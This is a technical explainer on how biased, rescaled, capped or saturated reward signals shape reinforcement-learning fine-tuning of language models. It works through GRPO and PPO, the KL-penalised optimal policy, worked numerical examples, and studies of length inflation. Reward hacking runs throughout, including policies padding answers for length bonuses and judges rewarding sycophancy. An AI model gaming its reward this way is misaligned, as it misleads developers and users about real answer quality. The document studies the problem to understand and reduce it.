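# How biased or saturated reward signals change what reinforcement-learning fine-tuning learns

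## What is a reward signal, and when is it biased or saturated?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model generates its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. That number is the reward signal. It may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks the answer. In every case it is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and its errors often follow a pattern, such as higher scores for longer answers.

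The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A faulty reward harms training by making wrong responses more probable or by failing to make right ones more probable.

### One training step

Given a prompt such as a school mathematics problem, the policy generates several responses, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses tokens with some randomness, so the responses differ. A scorer gives each finished response a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline to get the response's advantage, which is positive if the response scored better than the baseline and negative if it scored worse. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that tokens in responses with positive advantages become more probable and tokens in responses with negative advantages become less probable. The process then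 repeats with the updated policy.

Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the dominant method in early large-scale work with human feedback, trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt:

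advantage of response *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the four answers in a group are right, for example, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question. In the simplest version, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless digression in a correct solution as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

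GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The reward variance, which is the spread of rewards across one policy's responses to one prompt, therefore matters as well as the rewards' accuracy. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the formula's denominator so that the division still works when the rewards are equal.

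PPO and GRPO both limit the size of each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved a set proportion away from its value under the policy that generated the batch, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. Many training runs also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, multiplied by a coefficient, beta. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training loss. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker, leaves it out.

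Developers add the penalty because they expect the reward to be wrong somewhere. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that a policy free to drift from the reference model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Staying near the reference model keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### Where the scores come from

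A reward model starts from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it to the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

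P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as the gap grows. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The formula contains only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well, and a single score means little without another to compare it with.

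An example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, also shows how bias enters a reward signal. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised the user to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. It names a different man, but it is also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the preference. Even with thousands of comparisons, a reward model can separate these properties only to the extent that they vary independently in the data. If good answers in the dataset are mostly long, length is a simple and fairly accurate predictor of preference, and the fitted model may rely on it.

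Developers can also use a language model as the judge instead of a human annotator. The judge either picks the better of two responses or scores each one directly, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This costs much less than human labour, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic preferences.

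For mathematics and code, a verifier can often replace preferences. It compares the final answer with a stored solution, or runs a program against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This removes most of the subjectivity but makes the signal narrow, because a check on the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Verifiers also sometimes reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists self-reward as another source, in which the model under training scores its own responses.

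### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The true reward is the score that the designers would give if they could measure what they want. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Wang and colleagues call the difference between them the proxy gap, and say that a reward is misspecified whenever the proxy fails to preserve the true reward's ranking of responses.

A misspecified reward does not always lead to reward hacking. The term is best reserved for cases where the proxy reward rises during training while the true reward stalls or falls. Some researchers use it only when the true reward falls, but the broader definition is more practical here because a policy whose answers get longer and score higher without getting better is already departing from what its designers wanted. A reward can also fail without any hacking. If it gives every response the same score, the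 proxy reward cannot rise and the policy does not learn. Bias and saturation can therefore cause different kinds of harm, although one faulty scorer may well produce both.

### The kinds of distortion

The ways in which a proxy can depart from the true reward fall into a few types.

| Distortion | What happens to the scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Every score moves by the same amount | A reward model scores all answers two points too high |
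| Constant rescaling | One positive factor multiplies every score | An engineer divides a judge's ten-point marks by ten |
| Bending | The order survives, but gaps shrink unevenly | A curve squeezes all good answers into the range from 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Clipping | A limit replaces every score beyond it | Training code turns any score above 5 into 5 |
| Ceiling | Good and excellent responses share the top mark | A judge gives full marks to an adequate translation and to a superb one |
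| Floor | Bad and nearly right responses share the bottom mark | A test suite gives 0 to an empty file and to a program with one slip |
| Random error | Some scores are wrong, whatever the response contains | A software fault reverses one verdict in twenty |
| Systematic error: length | Longer responses score higher at equal quality | A reward model prefers the padded version of the same summary |
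| Systematic error: format | Layout or notation changes the score | A checker rejects correct answers written as fractions |
| Systematic error: agreement | Endorsing the user's view raises the score | A judge favours reviews that praise the user's essay |

Shifting and rescaling preserve the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. Bending the scores with a curve preserves the order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps. Range compression is any shrinking of the gaps, whether by a constant factor or by a curve. Clipping sets all scores beyond a limit to that limit, so no later processing of the clipped scores can recover the differences between them. A ceiling or floor in the scorer has the same effect, though nobody chose it.

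Random and systematic errors can both rank a worse response above a better one, but only systematic errors can be predicted from the response's text. If a fault reverses one verdict in twenty regardless of what the response contains, the policy cannot write in a way that makes favourable reversals more likely. If a judge overrates long answers, every long answer gets a small bonus, so the policy can increase its reward by writing more. The same happens when a judge overrates agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when it displaces accuracy.

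### Two meanings of "saturated"

A reward signal is saturated when responses of different quality, or all the responses to a prompt, receive the same or nearly the same reward. The literature uses "saturation" for two situations that look identical in the training logs.

In one case, the scorer fails to distinguish good outputs from better ones. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this in machine translation, where a judge that reads each candidate translation in isolation often gives the same maximum score to candidates of clearly different quality. Without a better translation for comparison, the judge can mistake a fluent mistranslation for a good one. The model could still learn from the differences between candidates, but the rewards don't reflect them. *GRRM* proposes a scorer that reads the whole group of candidates together and ranks them.

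*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a group of responses to a prompt as reward-saturated when they all receive the maximum reward. In the paper's setting, this means that every sampled answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This can happen even when the verifier works perfectly, because the prompt has become too easy for the policy. The remedies are to use harder prompts or to put failures back into the group, for example by instructing the policy to produce wrong solutions for contrast. When a problem is so hard that every answer is wrong, the policy learns as little from the group as it does when every answer is correct.

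Under GRPO both situations produce zero advantages, so an engineer cannot tell them apart from the rewards alone and has to read the responses or score them with a finer-grained measure. Even then, the answer depends on what the true reward is. Suppose eight solutions all reach the right number, but three of them use faulty reasoning. The policy has mastered the problem if the designers care only about the number, but if they care about the reasoning, the verifier is saturated, because it cannot score the five sound solutions above the three faulty ones.

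Saturation also comes in degrees. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a group as fully saturated when every candidate scores above 0.95, so the scores can still differ slightly. GRPO magnifies these differences, including any caused by error, because it divides by a tiny standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the term more loosely, calling a whole training run saturated when its average reward has levelled off near a ceiling, even though individual groups still vary. Saturation in this sense describes the run's progress and doesn't necessarily mean the reward is faulty.

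### Why accurate ranking is not enough

Developers commonly test a reward model on pairs of responses it did not see in training, measuring how often it agrees with the annotators about which response is better. High agreement is reassuring, but it only shows accuracy on the test responses, and fine-tuning leads the language model to produce different ones.

A response can earn a high proxy score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The update raises the probability of both kinds alike. As training goes on, easy improvements in quality run out, and overrated responses can make up a growing share of the high scorers. The policy now generates text that was rare or absent in the preference data, where nobody has checked the reward model's accuracy. Pan and colleagues add that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so any dataset covers only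 a small fraction of them, and a reward model must extrapolate further as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Pair accuracy also weights errors by how common they are in the test. A reward model that errs only when one response is several times the usual length will score very well if such pairs are rare. If a policy then learns to write at that length, the error will affect its reward on nearly every prompt. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, has the same problem even without training, because a larger N makes it more likely to draw an overrated response.

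Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimisation was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. When they optimised against the proxies, using PPO and best-of-N, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

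Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The score was *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning and *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-N. Roughly, α determines the early gain and β the later decline. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

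They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy's failure outside its training data, which is a systematic error rather than a random one. For example, a reward model that has only seen cases where longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen optimised policies give very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. If the proxy were instead the gold reward plus independent noise (normally distributed, or small and bounded), optimisation would waste some effort selecting answers whose noise happened to be high, but the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did.

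The paper acknowledges limits to this set-up. The gold scores come from a model rather than a person, and a proxy built on the same architecture may share the gold model's mistakes. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. The rise and fall is therefore firm evidence about using one learned reward model in place of another, but more tentative evidence about human preferences.

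Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. In this model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the allowed KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the preference data therefore adds only a small, fixed amount to how far the policy should move.

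## Which distortions change the policy, according to the mathematics?

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus beta (β) times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward and any positive β, exactly one policy achieves the maximum, and it can be written as a formula. We can use the formula to calculate which policy a shifted, rescaled, biased or capped reward would produce if training reached the maximum. GRPO transforms the rewards before using them, so some of these distortions affect it differently.

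### The optimal policy for a given reward

For one prompt, the best policy gives each response this probability:

optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of "reference probability × exp(reward / β)" over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula, which it credits to earlier work, to train a policy on preference comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The formula is the same for a learned reward model and a verifier because only the source of the reward differs, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

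The proof is short. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective for an arbitrary policy *q* as

average reward − β × KL(*q*, reference) = β log Z − β × KL(*q*, optimal policy)

The term β log Z does not depend on *q*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore the only *q* that maximizes the right-hand side.

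Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes Z:

optimal odds of A against B = reference odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

A reward gap equal to β multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, and a gap of five times β multiplies them by about 148. So β sets how large a reward gap has to be to change the odds substantially.

### What follows for each distortion

**A shared shift does not change the optimal policy.** If every response to a prompt gains two points, the gap between any two of them stays the same, and so do the odds of the policy choosing one over the other. The shift may differ from prompt to prompt. A judge can score all poems too low and all computer programs too high without doing harm at the optimum, provided it shifts the scores of all responses to the same prompt equally. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a prompt-dependent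 amount, and prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Preference comparisons determine a Bradley–Terry reward model only up to such a shift, so this ambiguity is harmless.

**Multiplying all rewards by *c* has the same effect as dividing β by *c***, since only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. A test of ranking accuracy cannot detect the difference because accuracy does not depend on how far apart the rewards are, a point made in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

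Random errors in a verifier also rescale the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) models a verifier that flips verdicts at fixed rates for each prompt. The average reward gap between right and wrong responses then falls from 1 to 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. With rates of 10% and 20%, the gap is 0.7. The objective depends only on average rewards, so its optimum is the same as with a perfect verifier and β divided by 0.7.

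**The effect of a length bias grows exponentially with response length.** Suppose the reward is quality plus a bonus of *b* per token. In addition to the effect of quality, the bonus multiplies a response's probability by exp(*b* × length / β), so every additional β/*b* tokens multiply it by *e*. A per-token bonus that is small compared with typical quality differences can therefore outweigh them when responses differ enough in length.

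**Capping the reward preserves the reference model's odds between responses at or above the cap**, because they all receive the same reward. Training shifts probability to these responses from those below the cap, but it does not favour an excellent response over one that only just reaches the cap. A verifier that returns 1 or 0 is the extreme case. It multiplies the odds of every accepted response against every rejected one by exp(1/β), whether or not the accepted response is correct.

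### A worked example

In this invented example, a prompt has only four possible responses, each with a probability of 25% under the reference model. Quality falls as length rises. With β = 0.2, the formula gives these policies, in rounded percentages.

| Response | Quality | Length (tokens) | Reference | Clean reward | Length bias | Halved range | Cap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 100 | 25% | 68% | 16% | 49% | 31% |
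| B | 0.8 | 200 | 25% | 25% | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| C | 0.5 | 400 | 25% | 6% | 26% | 14% | 31% |
| D | 0.2 | 600 | 25% | 1% | 43% | 7% | 7% |
| Mean quality | | | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Mean length | | | 325 | 148 | 407 | 206 | 259 |

The clean column uses quality itself as the reward. Response A has a reward of 1.0, which is five times β, and exp(5) is about 148. The corresponding values for B, C and D are about 55, 12 and 3. The four values add up to 218, so A's share is 148/218, or 68%.

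The next column adds a bonus of 0.2 per 100 tokens, so the rewards become 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. A and B now tie because the bonus for B's extra 100 tokens exactly offsets its lower quality. D, the worst response, has the highest reward and becomes the most likely. Mean quality drops to 0.50, below the reference model's 0.63. The average proxy reward rises from about 1.28 under the reference model to 1.31, so this is a small-scale example of reward hacking.

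A smaller bias would be harder to notice. With a bonus of 0.05 per 100 tokens, the rewards are 1.05, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. The order is still correct, so accuracy on a test that compares pairs of responses would be perfect. But the probability of A falls from 68% to 58%, and the mean length rises from 148 to 177 tokens.

Raising β weakens the effect of the large bias, but also the effect of quality. At a β of 1, the reward with the bonus of 0.2 gives D only 28%, while the clean reward gives A only 35%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises D's share under the biased reward to 61%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring of the responses that have nonzero probability under the reference model. Under the biased reward, that is D alone. The penalty applies to the reward as a whole, so no choice of β can separate quality from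 the bonus.

Halving the range gives rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1. This preserves the ranking and produces the same policy as the clean reward with β doubled to 0.4, so the policy improves in the right direction but less far. The cap at 0.5 gives A, B and C the same reward, so training lowers D's probability but no longer changes the relative probabilities of the other three. A, B and C end up equally likely only because they started that way. If the reference model had made C four times as likely as A, C would still be four times as likely after training.

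All this assumes a fixed reference model. In the iterative version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each round starts by setting the reference to the current policy. If the reward stayed the same, each round would multiply the probabilities by exp(reward / β) again, so two full rounds would equal one round at half the β. Two rounds with the halved range would reach the clean policy of 68, 25, 6 and 1%. Two rounds with the large length bias would raise D to 61%. *DeepSeekMath* also retrains the reward model between rounds, which might reduce such a bias before it compounds.

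### What GRPO's division does to small differences

GRPO updates the policy with advantages, which are rewards minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cancels any shift that the whole group shares. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels constant rescaling, because halving the rewards also halves their spread. The halved range in the example would therefore leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. A nonlinear distortion can still change them. For qualities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the advantages are +1.14, +0.16 and −1.30. If a curve compresses those scores to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the advantages become +0.83, +0.58 and −1.41. The division restores their overall size, but the middle response's advantage is now over three times what it should be.

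The same division enlarges any difference that remains in a group, however small and whatever its cause. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommendation, works out the case of eight responses where seven have equal rewards and one scores slightly higher. Even if the difference is a thousandth of a point, the higher one gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, the same as for one right answer among seven wrong ones.

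If that small difference comes from a bias, the consequences can be serious. Suppose the length bonus in the example with responses A, B and C drops to only 0.01 per 100 tokens, and the scorer caps its quality marks at 0.5 before adding the bonus.

| Response | Quality | Bonus | Reward | Advantage | Reward, quality capped | Advantage, quality capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | +1.14 | 0.51 | −1.07 |
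| B | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.82 | +0.16 | 0.52 | −0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.54 | −1.30 | 0.54 | +1.34 |

Without the cap, the bonus makes almost no difference, and the update reinforces A, the best response. With the cap, only the bonus separates the three rewards. Their standard deviation falls from 0.193 to 0.0125, so dividing by it multiplies each gap by about 80 instead of about 5. The update now reinforces C, the longest and worst response, about as strongly as it previously reinforced A. Experiments with planted errors can test whether a bias takes over this way during training.

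It matters whether the training code clips the score before or after adding the bonus. If it clipped at 0.5 after adding the bonus, all three rewards would be 0.5 and every advantage would be zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the group, including to write at length. The reversal requires a signal that saturates for quality but still varies with something else.

Under the optimal-policy formula with β at 0.2, rewards of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.54 would give A, B and C probabilities of 31%, 33% and 36%, barely changed from equal shares. These rewards span only 0.03, but GRPO's advantages for them span 2.4. If an optimiser treated those advantages as rewards and solved the penalised problem exactly, C would get more than 99.9% of the probability.

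By the rescaling rule above, dividing rewards by their standard deviation is the same as multiplying β by it. The KL penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward term, on prompts where the scores barely differ. El Mansouri and colleagues give the corresponding result for a perfect verifier with rewards of 1 and 0. In an idealised round of GRPO, the odds of success become the reference odds times exp(1 / (β × standard deviation)), ignoring a small constant. At a success rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. At a success rate of 1%, it increases the weight about tenfold.

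Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which gives some protection only against spreads of about the constant's size or less. In the capped example, a constant of 0.0001 shrinks the advantages by less than 1%, while one of 0.01 nearly halves them.

### Leaving the division out

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that keeps only the reward minus the group mean. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

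For the three responses with the small bonus, the Dr. GRPO advantages are +0.22, +0.03 and −0.25. With quality capped, they are −0.013, −0.003 and +0.017. The update still favours C, so removing the division does not correct the bias. But the update towards C is about thirteen times weaker than the earlier one towards A, and it would have little effect in a batch with other prompts whose scores reflect real differences in quality. Under GRPO, the capped prompt would carry as much weight as any other. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that this weights each group in proportion to its share of the batch's reward variance.

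Liu, Chen and colleagues object instead that GRPO gives too much weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, since those have the smallest spread. This effect is limited when rewards are either 1 or 0. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation varies only by a factor of about 1.5 between the most lopsided group and an even split. With the 64 samples per question that DeepSeekMath used, the factor is about 4. The net effect on the policy is smaller still. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with such rewards GRPO's total update remains proportional to the group's standard deviation. A lopsided group contains few responses of the rarer kind, which partly offsets their larger advantages. The spread of graded scores from a reward model or a judge has no lower limit, so the risk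 of magnifying a tiny bias arises mainly with those scores.

The division also enlarges random noise in graded scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise and argues that the division helps when quality accounts for most of the spread and harms when noise does. The paper tests this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference on mathematics problems with a verifier. Both results fit the argument, but the experiment did not measure how much of the score spread was noise, and a language model judged the AlpacaEval answers.

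*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language models as agents, shows that when rewards contain noise, the squared error in GRPO's estimate of the update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards while the noise stays the same therefore quadruples this bound.

The division can also change where training ends up, not only how fast it gets there. In a group of two, it preserves only which response scored higher, so a gap of 0.001 and a gap of 1 give identical advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines an unusual kind of reward that depends on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for giving a different answer. For one such bonus, the division shifted the predicted probability at which training settles by up to 0.19. Policies with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01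 of the predicted values in groups of four and eight.

An advantage is a poor measure of a response's quality because it depends on the rest of the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* calculates the effect of adding artificial failures to a group in which every answer is correct. Adding one wrong answer to eight correct ones raises the advantage of each correct answer from zero to +0.33, and adding eight raises it to +0.97, even though the correct answers have not changed. The advantage keeps growing with each added failure, but the paper warns that larger advantages do not lead to better performance.

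### What the formulas leave out

The optimal-policy formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but real runs usually stop earlier. A small bias that would eventually shift the policy a long way may change it little in a few hundred steps. Accurate but weak rewards can also have too little effect in that time, and Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training even when the reward ranks outputs perfectly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges that PPO and GRPO also maximise substitutes that only approximate the penalised objective.

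Clipping slows the approach further. Suppose the training code stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% per batch. In the example with the large length bias, D's probability has to rise from 25% to 43%, a factor of 1.7. If a single token decided whether the policy wrote D, this rise would take at least three batches. A response's probability can rise faster when it depends on many tokens, because each token's probability can rise by 20% per batch.

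Liu, Chen and colleagues justify leaving out the KL penalty for reasoning tasks by arguing that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays as accurate when the policy moves away from its starting point. The argument is fair if the verifier has no systematic errors, but a verifier that accepts a particular kind of wrong answer will keep accepting it however common it becomes. Without the penalty, the objective also no longer has a single best policy. Any mixture of top-scoring responses is equally good, and the mixture that training produces depends on which of them the policy happened to sample and reinforce first.

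The formula also sets the distribution for each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If long answers earn a bonus on some prompts, the policy may start to write long answers on prompts where length earns no bonus.

Finally, the formula covers every possible response, including those the reference model would almost never write, but the policy can only learn from responses it samples. If a response that exploits a flaw in the reward has a probability of one in ten thousand, it will appear in roughly one of every 160 groups of 64 responses. Until then, the flaw has no direct effect on training. Once such a response appears and scores well, the update makes it more likely, so later groups contain it more often, and the policy can move towards it much faster than the early part of the run would suggest.

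## What does a policy learn from a reward that favours length?

A length bias can affect training from the first step, before the policy finds any rare exploit, because the responses in almost every group differ in length. In theory, the effect of the bias grows exponentially with response length, and in practice many runs do produce increasingly long answers. But longer answers can also be better, and training can lengthen answers even when the reward does not depend on length, so anyone who sees length rise in a training log has to work out the cause.

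### How length enters the reward

Part of the bias comes from preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers on technical forums by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply, as instructed. Always choosing the longer answer matches the preference label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

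These imbalances are modest, but the reward models fitted to the data relied on length much more. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the rewards for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. Where the gap became large, the reward model usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not the annotators had preferred it. The reward models may therefore have learned to favour length from a small number of easy pairs, and learned little else from the harder ones.

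Balancing the data helped only partly. The researchers removed pairs until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one at any difference in length. The correlation fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy on held-out WebGPT pairs also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. These were 7-billion-parameter reward models from 2023, and a later section covers audits of current ones.

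Rubrics can favour length even without preference data. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents. Each question came with at least seven criteria, and at least five of them had to cite specific values from the document. The reward was the share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. Such criteria mostly check whether an answer includes something, so adding another value can raise the reward, while a redundant sentence usually doesn't lower it. During training the median answer grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens. The trained model also failed the criteria against invented content slightly more often, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a side effect of writing more to satisfy more criteria.

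### How much of the early progress was length

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of training came from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on each of the three reward models and compared them with the same models before reinforcement learning. As a control, they ran PPO again with a reward based only on length. This reward was highest at a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset, and fell in proportion to the distance from that target. As a second control, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

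| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

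The third row comes from sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands. By this measure, length accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. Stack's share may be lower because its answers were already close to the length limit.

PPO had moved most WebGPT and Stack answers into length bands that the starting model rarely reached, so the method had few answers to compare. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together. Length still explained about 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD.

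The language models that judged the win rates may themselves favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the success of the length-only reward. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so something other than length had improved. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty caused this improvement, because repetitive filler would be very improbable under the starting model and adding descriptive detail reaches the target length with a smaller penalty. Without the penalty, the length-only policy wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51%.

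The experiment shows that a win rate is weak evidence for a learned reward model if a reward that only counts tokens can achieve the same rate. The extra text may still have had value.

Some of the extra text was unnecessary. Standardising the WebGPT rewards with a running mean and standard deviation cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. On Stack, using a reward model trained on balanced data led to answers of 148 tokens. These were shorter than the answers before PPO and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, both changes produced policies that lost to ordinary PPO.

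### What a current model gains from doubling its answers

These were small models trained on old data, and it would be reasonable to expect better reward models to have reduced the problem. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that it persists. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on chat prompts, using a recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They then repeated the training with a method they call Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which shrinks the reward of longer answers:

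rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α × length / mean length of the group)

The tests were Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval. In Arena-Hard-Auto, a judge model compares answers to difficult chat prompts. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not corrected for length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval | Mean tokens |
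|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, ordinary GRPO added 1,172 tokens to the average Qwen3-8B answer. The rescaled run added seven and scored higher, so almost none of the growth was needed for that score. With the smaller model, the rescaled run kept about a fifth of the growth. These are averages, so some prompts may still have needed longer answers. Length rose early in the rescaled run and then fell, but it kept rising under ordinary GRPO.

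Whether the Qwen3-4B result counts as reward hacking or a success depends on which score one treats as the true reward. Under ordinary GRPO, the model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto, which was not corrected for length, but lost 6 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval.

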